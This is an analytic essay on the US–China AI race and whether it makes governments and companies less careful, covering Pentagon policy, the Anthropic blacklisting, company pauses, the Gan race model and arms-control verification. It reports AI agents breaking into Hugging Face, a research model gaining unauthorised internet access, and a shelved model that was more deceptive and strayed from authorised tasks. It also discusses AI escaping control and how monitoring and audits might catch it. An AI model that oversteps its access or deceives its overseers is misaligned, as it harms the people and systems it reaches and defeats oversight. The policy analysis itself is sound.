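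Two further questions help apply the test before the outcome is known. The first is whether the rival is greedy, as the deterrence model assumes, or insecure, as the spiral model assumes. Glaser treats the insecure rival as the harder case in *Fear Factor* (2024). The second is how easily a state can defend itself. Nuclear weapons can protect even a weak country, as North Korea shows, and Glaser adds in GW Research (2012) that distance also helps, especially across water. China kept a small nuclear force for decades while the superpowers built tens of thousands of warheads, and neither attacked it.

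The United States has two oceans and a large nuclear arsenal, so by this test it can stay secure after losing more arms races than its leaders usually assume. Rushing to build superintelligence would be justified if coming second threatened the country's ability to retaliate and building it faster were the best way to preserve that ability. Hardening nuclear communications and protecting submarines would address that threat more directly, and would be much less likely to frighten China.

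### The comparison with the early Cold War

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) thinks the AI rivalry most resembles the years that led to the Cuban missile crisis. He describes two uncontrolled races, one between the superpowers and one between American companies, which he compares to Mafia families fighting over the drug trade. He also likens the American lead in AI to the atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949. Harry Truman's government was restrained in using that monopoly, and Ferguson doubts that Xi Jinping expects the same of Washington today. He writes that reports of AI in the 2026 war with Iran almost certainly exaggerated its importance, but almost certainly also frightened America's adversaries.

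Ferguson fears that China might act before an American cyberattack could cripple it. The obvious target is Taiwan, which makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. Without invading, China could claim the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and leave the United States to decide whether to fight over them. To avoid such a crisis, Ferguson wants Washington and Beijing to agree on arms control for AI and to keep the most dangerous models from spreading, as the nuclear powers did with nuclear weapons from the late 1960s.

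Some of the comparison with the atomic bomb is already out of date. Ferguson wrote in June that the United States would have a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos at least six months before China did. By October, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had roughly matched the version of Mythos released that June. The American atomic monopoly lasted four years, which gave the American and Soviet governments more time to get used to it.

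He also thinks China should want to discuss limits now because it is behind and therefore vulnerable, though he recognises that the Soviet Union would not discuss them until it had caught up. But the Soviet Union was vulnerable too in 1946, when the United States proposed international control of atomic energy under a plan that would have let the Americans keep their bombs until the controls were working. Stalin rejected the plan and hurried to build his own bomb. China might well reason the same way, unless the United States offered terms that did not preserve the American lead.

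The old remedies are also harder to apply to AI than to the weapons of that period. Governments bought the missiles, so a president who learned that he was ahead could cancel an order. Companies build AI for paying customers and would have reason to continue even if both governments lost interest in racing. Nuclear technology, by contrast, has been more military than commercial. Ferguson notes that the first bomb came six years before the first nuclear power station, and that the world now has about 12,300 warheads but only 436 reactors.

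AI capabilities are also harder to measure than missile stockpiles. Satellites could settle whether there was a missile gap because launchers are large and stay in place. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists cites the AI researcher Missy Cummings, who warns that a state can fairly easily fake progress in AI and that its rivals may then spend heavily trying to match something nobody can do. The Soviet air show of 1955 similarly exaggerated the size of a bomber fleet, but that claim could be checked with photographs from spy planes, which can't reveal whether a state's AI works as claimed.

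The greatest difference is that an advanced AI system may be dangerous while its developers are still training and testing it, whereas a missile does nothing until somebody launches it. Submarines steadied the Cold War because their weapons could sit unused for decades. The closest historical case to an accident during AI development is the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk. The statistical studies leave out such disasters because they count only wars. If the United States and China raced to superintelligence, avoided war and then lost control of what they had built, the race would count as one that ended peacefully under Wallace's method.

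## Whether rivalry has made governments and companies less careful so far

In the formal models, fear of a rival gives a state a reason to take fewer precautions. It is hard to tell whether this has happened with AI, because people neglect precautions for many reasons. A lapse is evidence about the arms race only if competition between states helped cause it. A company that skips a test to release its chatbot before a domestic competitor's would have done the same if China had no AI industry.

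Officials' and executives' statements about their motives are weak evidence, since China is a respectable excuse for things they may have wanted to do anyway. Their stated reasons are more believable when the decision would make little sense without a foreign rival. Decisions to be more careful are also evidence. If rivalry reliably made governments and companies less careful, there should have been few such decisions in 2026, when Chinese models were close behind American ones.

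### An order to accept more risk

The clearest case is the AI strategy issued on 9 January by the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth told senior Pentagon leaders and commanders that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, "and therefore speed wins". He concluded that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

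Hegseth may have meant only that offices should not wait until they all agree, rather than "alignment" in the AI researchers' sense. The memorandum doesn't define the word, and elsewhere it uses "aligned" to describe policies that match each other. Either way, he was telling officials to accept more risk in return for speed.

His memorandum orders the armed forces to get the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and makes suppliers' ability to deliver that fast a main criterion for future purchases. It lists testing and certification as possible "blockers" and lets a new Barrier Removal Board waive any requirement that is not set by law. It also tells officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war. One of its seven flagship projects is to develop AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Offices must measure how quickly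 they deploy AI and how much people use it. The memorandum does not require a similar count of failures or accidents, though its classified annex might.

The Pentagon seems to have taken the deadline seriously. An official quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026) said the Pentagon had recently integrated a version of Google's Gemini four days after its commercial release. Four days is little time to learn how a model behaves in military work, whatever testing Google did first.

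The memorandum meets the test better than any other case. It uses the phrase "AI arms race" and justifies accepting risk by claiming that there is a race, although it names no country, only "adversaries" and "the enemy". Hegseth dislikes bureaucracy and would probably have removed some of these rules anyway. The memorandum also shows only what he ordered, not whether it caused harm, and no known accident has resulted from it.

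### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The same memorandum required officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts within 180 days. This led to a conflict with Anthropic, whose Claude models the military was already using. ChinaTechNews' *US AI arms race* (2026) reports that Anthropic had reduced 25 pages of restrictions to two conditions, which barred the military from using its products for domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

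On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him three days to accept all lawful uses. Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

In mid-July the Air Force told many of the largest military contractors to remove Anthropic's products from the software they used for weapons and control systems. Contractors that missed the 1 September deadline stood to lose all their Pentagon business. Within a month the contractors heard that they could ignore the instruction for now, pending the outcome of Anthropic's lawsuits.

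The courts then disagreed. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one of two designations as "unlawful retaliation" but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). A month later an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which Hegseth had made under a different law. The majority worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail (Defense News, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). Anthropic replied throughout that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. It asked for a rehearing in October, and in late November Morse thought the full court would probably grant one (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels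 Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). By September the Pentagon was already preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

Rivalry explains only part of this. A defence secretary who thinks he is in a race has an extra reason to reject a supplier's limits, and the contract clause came from a document about winning such a race. But many defence ministries would object to a supplier deciding how they may use a weapon, even without a rival in AI. The judges' worry about a model shutting down also applies to any war.

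The arms race does not explain the blacklisting itself well, because the ban deprived the military of some of the best models available. The National Security Agency, which breaks into foreign networks and protects American ones, kept using Anthropic's Mythos model for hacking despite the ban. One recently departed official said that giving it up would have been "unilateral disarmament", so in this case fear of foreign powers helped Anthropic.

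How much caution the military has lost is also unclear. Anthropic's two conditions were one check on autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon's own rules are another. The January memorandum ordered officials to align all existing AI guidance with its directives, so those rules may now be weaker.

### China as an argument against regulation

On 21 May President Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI, saying that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead" (binarybreakaway, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, 2026). The draft would have given the government access to advanced models 90 days before release. Under the order he signed on 2 June, the government asks for access about a month before release (Defense One, *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive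 order*, 2026).

This looks like rivalry reducing caution, by 60 days per model. But PPC Land cites a consultant who attributes the delay to pushback from industry, including the venture capitalist David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Companies have commercial reasons to dislike a three-month wait, and they may have talked about China only because it was the most persuasive way to make their case. Trump may have believed the argument even if the people making it had other motives.

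Even if the American lead is six months, a 90-day review would cut it by less than half, because the review would delay a model's release, not the research on its successor. Chinese companies that learn from American models by using them would have to wait as well. The fear of losing the lead is a stronger argument against slowing development itself. When more than 1,300 AI workers called for such a slowdown, people in the administration and elsewhere answered, "What about China?"

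American policy has nevertheless become more cautious since early 2025, when Trump began undoing his predecessor's rules. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, counts the June order and a national security memorandum issued four days later as signs of a change. In August officials told the leading companies that the government would check that new models could not be used to make biological weapons or break into nuclear communications. Officials were worried partly about what foreign hackers could do with AI, so rivalry was probably one reason for the caution.

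Two weaknesses of the review are that it exempts open models, which include many of China's, and that its terms are secret. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent in September, advocates of AI regulation asked Trump to publish the terms.

### Companies that loosened their rules, and companies that stopped

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. The company dropped that promise on 24 February 2026 in a new version of its safety policy, which relies instead on measures such as published risk reports and outside reviews.

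Anthropic gave competition as its reason. In a passage of the policy quoted by PC Gamer, the company argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

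Anthropic loosened its policy because of competition from other companies, some of them Chinese, though its closest rivals are American. The Pentagon is unlikely to have forced the change, even though the new policy took effect the day Hegseth met Amodei. A company does not rewrite such a policy in a few hours, and two days later Anthropic refused Hegseth's demand.

State rivalry may still have mattered indirectly. According to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no AI company could slow down without help from regulators. If that is true, and fear of China keeps the government from regulating speed, then that fear is prolonging a commercial race that began for other reasons.

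OpenAI, by contrast, acted more cautiously later in the year. In August, a month after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, 2026). It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it did so because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. It now trains its frontier models without a live connection.

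OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due for release in October. Its head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

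These decisions count against the idea that no company can stop during a race. But the two pauses were short compared with the American lead over China, which is probably four to eight months. Together they lasted less than four weeks, and the first covered only part of OpenAI's training. OpenAI stopped after its systems had got out, so the pauses show how it reacts to accidents rather than how careful it was beforehand. Nothing suggests that fear of China caused the accidents.

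China's Moonshot also gave up some capability by removing material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, still far above its predecessor's 33 per cent (The Next Web, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026). The model still roughly matched Mythos 5 at hacking, and since anyone can now download and retrain it, other people could put the missing material back. The precaution was small, but Moonshot took it while behind its rivals, a position in which *Racing to the Precipice* suggests companies would be reckless.

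### The White House Accord

Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Each company agreed to have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. In December the White House said the companies would have their safety teams and auditors by the end of the month, and that minimum standards would follow by 31 January 2027 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026).

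The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not limit the speed of AI development. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), by an economist at Texas A&M University, models what could happen without a speed limit. Three identical companies divide their computing power between research on stronger AI, safety research and serving customers. They face a dangerous period that starts when AI can automate AI engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any company ruins all three, and a company that gets through the period sooner has a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

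Gan compares this race with a rule that holds all three companies to the pace that is best for them as a group. The table gives the main results. Its second and third durations follow from the paper's formula.

| | Computing power spent on research | Length of the dangerous period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One slows down alone | 0.06% for that company, 35% for the others | 69 months for that company, 20 for the others | 57% |
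| All race, but spend 25% on safety instead of 5% | 75% | 16 months | 54% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The third row is closest to the accord. If the audits led every company to spend five times as much on safety, the danger would fall, but the companies would respond by racing harder, because each would still gain as much by finishing first. If the same safety spending came with a common rule on speed, the chance of catastrophe would be about 4 per cent.

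These figures depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, then set the strength of the contest so that companies would choose to spend half their computing power on research. The speed of the race is therefore an assumption of the model, not a result. If the danger at full speed is 25 per cent instead, the common rule lowers it to 3.8 per cent, a much smaller gain. If the dangerous period is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest produces the assumed race. A research share of 0.06 per cent is close to a halt, and no government has proposed enforcing a halt that lasts nearly six years. The rule that allows a year's delay is more realistic, but its benefit is much smaller.

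Gan's model bears on Anthropic's argument for dropping its pause. In that model, one company that slows down alone makes the world safer, though it achieves only 27 per cent of what the common rule would. Anthropic could answer that the companies in the model are equally careful and always spend the same share on safety, so the model leaves out Anthropic's main fear, that careful companies would fall behind and careless ones would lead.

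The model also leaves out what an auditor might do after finding a dangerous system. Tests kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market, and outside auditors could lead to more decisions like that. This is the strongest argument for the accord, but it depends on standards that don't exist yet and on companies choosing to follow them, since they can ignore them without penalty.

Gan's model includes no governments, yet the companies in it still race. If the model is roughly right, much of the haste in American AI would remain even if China stopped competing. Rivalry between states would matter mainly because it makes governments unwilling to impose a common rule. An American rule would not bind Moonshot or Alibaba, so officials would see the United States as being in the position of the company in the second row of the table, which slows down alone.

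### What people do in simulation games

The causes of real decisions are hard to separate, so some researchers watch how people behave in a simulated race. In the best-known game, Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and companies that are developing increasingly powerful AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games held over four years. The facilitators repeatedly saw races destabilise the simulated world, and thought international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. Players often reached agreements but had trouble making them last.

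The paper describes recurring patterns from the organisers' memory, not from a tally, so it gives no reliable figure for how often players cut back on safety. The organisers may also remember dramatic games better than dull ones.

Even an exact count would be hard to apply to Washington or Beijing. The game's designers decide how dangerous it is to neglect safety and how much a team gains by coming first, both of which experts dispute. Players face no real consequences if they lose control of a simulated AI, so they may take more risks than a president would. They may also be more careful than a president if they took part because they already worry about AI.

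The games show that intelligent people who understand the danger can still talk themselves into a race within a few hours. But the teams also face commercial competitors, so the games cannot show whether the foreign rival was the cause. A more useful experiment would give half the groups a foreign rival and the other half only domestic ones, then count the safety measures each group dropped.

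## Whether rivals who are preparing can still agree on limits

Advocates of strength think China will accept limits on AI only if it expects to lose without them. They can cite NATO's 1979 decision to deploy missiles while offering to negotiate them away. Their critics reply that an agreement needs trust and time, and that a race reduces both. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller writes that racing hard makes it more difficult to reassure a rival, but that restraint may not reassure it much either, because governments tend to notice what fits their existing suspicions.

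### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each country gave up little by agreeing, since neither was proposing to let a machine decide. Neither can check that the other is complying, because the software that runs nuclear forces is among each country's most closely guarded secrets.

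Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and made a little more progress in Washington that September. A few days before the September summit, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials. Chip export controls were not part of the discussion (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). On 25 September the White House announced a channel for reporting incidents and a continuing dialogue on AI, and the Chinese government confirmed both the next day (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

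Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said the two governments also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The dialogue included no commitment to slow development, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). The promises that followed the summit, about guardrails and human involvement in military decisions, were no more specific. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that public statements did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

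The United States and China have agreed to talk and to warn each other, but they have announced no limit on what either may build. Chip controls and heavy investment did not prevent this modest agreement, which counts against the view that preparation rules out diplomacy. But Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (ChinaTechNews, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The American lead thus gave him a reason not to make concessions, although advocates of strength expect a lead to win concessions from China.

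### Why AI is hard to limit by treaty

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who wrote another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. If a technology's military and civilian versions look different, as warships and cargo ships do, a rival can count the military ones from a distance. If they look alike, inspectors have to go inside, and governments will admit them only if there is little else to see. Governments can accept nuclear power inspections because an inspector in a reactor hall learns almost nothing about the country's tanks or its banks. To find out what an AI model is for, however, inspectors might need its algorithms, its training data and details of where it is in use, which would expose both military weaknesses and trade secrets. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

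They expect AI to make other weapons harder to count. A crewed warship needs living quarters, but an uncrewed cargo ship with hidden missile launchers might look like any other cargo ship.

Governments can sometimes make the military and civilian versions of a technology distinguishable again. In the early 1960s, American and Soviet nuclear missiles used much the same kind of launch site as space rockets. By the 1970s, military planners had moved the missiles into hardened underground silos to survive an attack, while civilian agencies kept their rockets above ground and designed them to lift heavy loads. These changes made missiles much easier to tell from space rockets, though nobody made them to help inspectors.

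Vaynman and Volpe want the leading states and companies to create such differences on purpose, through an "AI cartel". Its members would make military AI recognisable, for example by giving it a cryptographic watermark, running it on separate chips, or requiring it to show its reasoning in a form that auditors can follow. They would supply military AI only to countries that adopted the same rules, but they would not limit AI itself. Companies would join out of self-interest, since governments are large customers and exclusion is expensive. The American chemical industry, for example, faced losses of up to $600 million a year if it stayed outside the Chemical Weapons Convention.

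A state that cheated, however, would leave the watermark out, and finding unmarked systems would require the intrusive inspections that the cartel is meant to avoid. The Pentagon's hurry to adopt commercial models also makes it harder to keep military AI separate from civilian AI. AI could also escape control in a civilian laboratory that had labelled all its systems correctly.

Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that the cartel depends on conditions that may not hold. Cheating must bring only a small advantage and be quick to detect, the rules must not expose strategically important company secrets, and the first state to build AGI must not be able to eliminate its rivals. The cartel could therefore work if AI improves gradually, as Mazarr expects, but it would be too risky for any government to rely on if Aschenbrenner is right that a short lead could be decisive.

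### What inspectors could check

A limit on AI development would need a different kind of verification (how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement). Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment calls the science of verification "nascent" in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026). Most proposals begin with hardware, because buildings and chips are easier to find than software.

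| What inspectors check | What they could learn | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Large computing sites | Where they are and roughly how much power they use | What the computers are doing, and work spread over many small sites |
| Chips | How many a declared factory has made, and roughly where they are | Smuggled chips, old stocks and secret factories |
| Training runs | Whether declared chips did the work their owner reported | Runs on undeclared chips |
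| Models inside companies | What unreleased models can do | Models that the company conceals from them |

Locating a chip is fairly simple in principle. A server in a known place sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away.

The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that, to make training runs checkable, chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Developers would keep records of each run, and inspectors could examine a sample of chips to test whether the snapshots matched the records. If a country declared 100,000 chips and secretly used 5,000 of them for a forbidden run, inspectors who examined 60 chips at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 5,000.

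Better training methods would weaken this check, because they reduce the computing power needed to reach a given capability. If the requirement fell by two-thirds a year, the same forbidden run would need only about 560 chips two years later, and inspectors who sampled 60 chips would catch it just 28 per cent of the time. They could restore the original odds by examining about 540 chips, but a run that small might also fit on smuggled chips in an ordinary-looking building. Negotiators could keep lowering the size of run that needs permission, but that would bring more and more ordinary businesses under inspection, and Vaynman and Volpe's objection about secrets would apply again.

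Even complete knowledge of a country's hardware would not reveal how capable its models are. Companies can use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, a delay of the kind that undermines pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposes that every frontier company admit outside evaluators with much the same access as employees. They would examine the training process as well as finished models, like the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. This could work well within one country but is much harder between rivals, because an American evaluator inside a Chinese laboratory would learn how far China had got and perhaps how it got there. Each country could instead use its own evaluators and share only their verdicts, but its rival would have to trust them.

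Some things are probably impossible for any inspector to detect. A researcher can remember a better training method, and a thief can keep a stolen model on a few portable drives.

### The call to pace the frontier

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. They did not ask for a slowdown itself. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that one signatory, Danny Sawyer of Google, thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

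In September, Amodei asked for a slowdown, but not a halt to training. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), addressed to AI companies and governments, proposes three steps that need not happen strictly in order. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not others followed. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes such coordination difficult. Third, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, because today's models are advanced enough for researchers to learn from their failures.

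Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition was dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself, especially when the leading company had suggested it. Anton Leicht, also of the Carnegie Endowment, pointed out that the companies had not settled what "paced" development would mean. They could limit model capabilities, total computing power or the share of it used for research, and each limit would need different inspections.

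Trump indicated that he was not interested in the idea, and China's foreign ministry dismissed the appeal as "fearmongering". Singer attributes the Chinese reaction partly to fierce opposition to any American attempt to contain China's economy, and thinks it could change if Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models. Yet the two governments agreed on the incident channel less than two weeks after Amodei's essay appeared.

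The main objection to an American slowdown is that China would use the time to catch up. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, replies that the more important American advantage is in computing power for AI, of which the United States has about nine times as much as China. Suppose the United States has 900 units and China has 100. American companies could limit research to 100 units, match China even if it used all its chips for research, and still have 800 units for running AI in the economy and the armed forces. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, add that China would slow down too, because its companies would have weaker American models to distil (train their own models on the outputs) and less advanced methods to steal.

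These are good replies for a limited slowdown, but they are weaker if Chinese researchers make the important discoveries themselves, or if AI begins to improve itself quickly on a modest number of chips. Parrack's argument also depends on the United States keeping its advantage in chips. Amodei wants to preserve that advantage too, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) he calls for coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". This would protect the United States, but Beijing would have to accept a slower race that it would still be losing. Stalin rejected a similar bargain over atomic energy in 1946. A more attractive offer might release chips in stages for as long as China kept to the agreement, which follows Mueller's advice that rewards work best when they are continuous and conditional.

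### Hotlines and limits on capability

A channel for reporting AI incidents can be useful even while both countries race. If the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had broken into a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing might have taken it for an attack by the American government, and a prompt warning from Washington might have stopped them from retaliating. But OpenAI would first have to notice the escape and tell Washington. Beijing would then have to believe the explanation, even though a state that had attacked on purpose could also claim it was an accident. Computer logs might prove that it was an accident, if Washington were willing to share them.

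The channel does little to reduce the incentive to race, and in the RAND model it could slightly increase it. In the numerical example, mutual caution can last only while the harm from a disaster, c, is above 1.6. If the channel lowered c from 1.8 to 1.5, accelerating would become each country's best choice whatever the other did. This effect is probably small, because the channel makes an accidental war less likely but does not make AI easier to control, and it is not a reason to go without a channel.

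Limits on capability would constrain the race directly, but they need far more verification. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 and agreed on their first limits on nuclear missiles in 1972, by which time satellites could count launchers. Rivals in AI may not have nine years to do the same. Waiting also makes a limit less valuable. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a pause does not remove the danger from capabilities already past the safety threshold, so the risk continues until safety research catches up.

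An accident could make both governments suddenly willing to accept limits. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), an overview on LessWrong, ends with a scenario in which the two countries combine several verification methods after such an accident. They could do this quickly only if the methods already worked. Chips that save snapshots, for example, have to be designed and installed before inspectors can use them. Either country could start testing these chips in its own data centres without the other's agreement.
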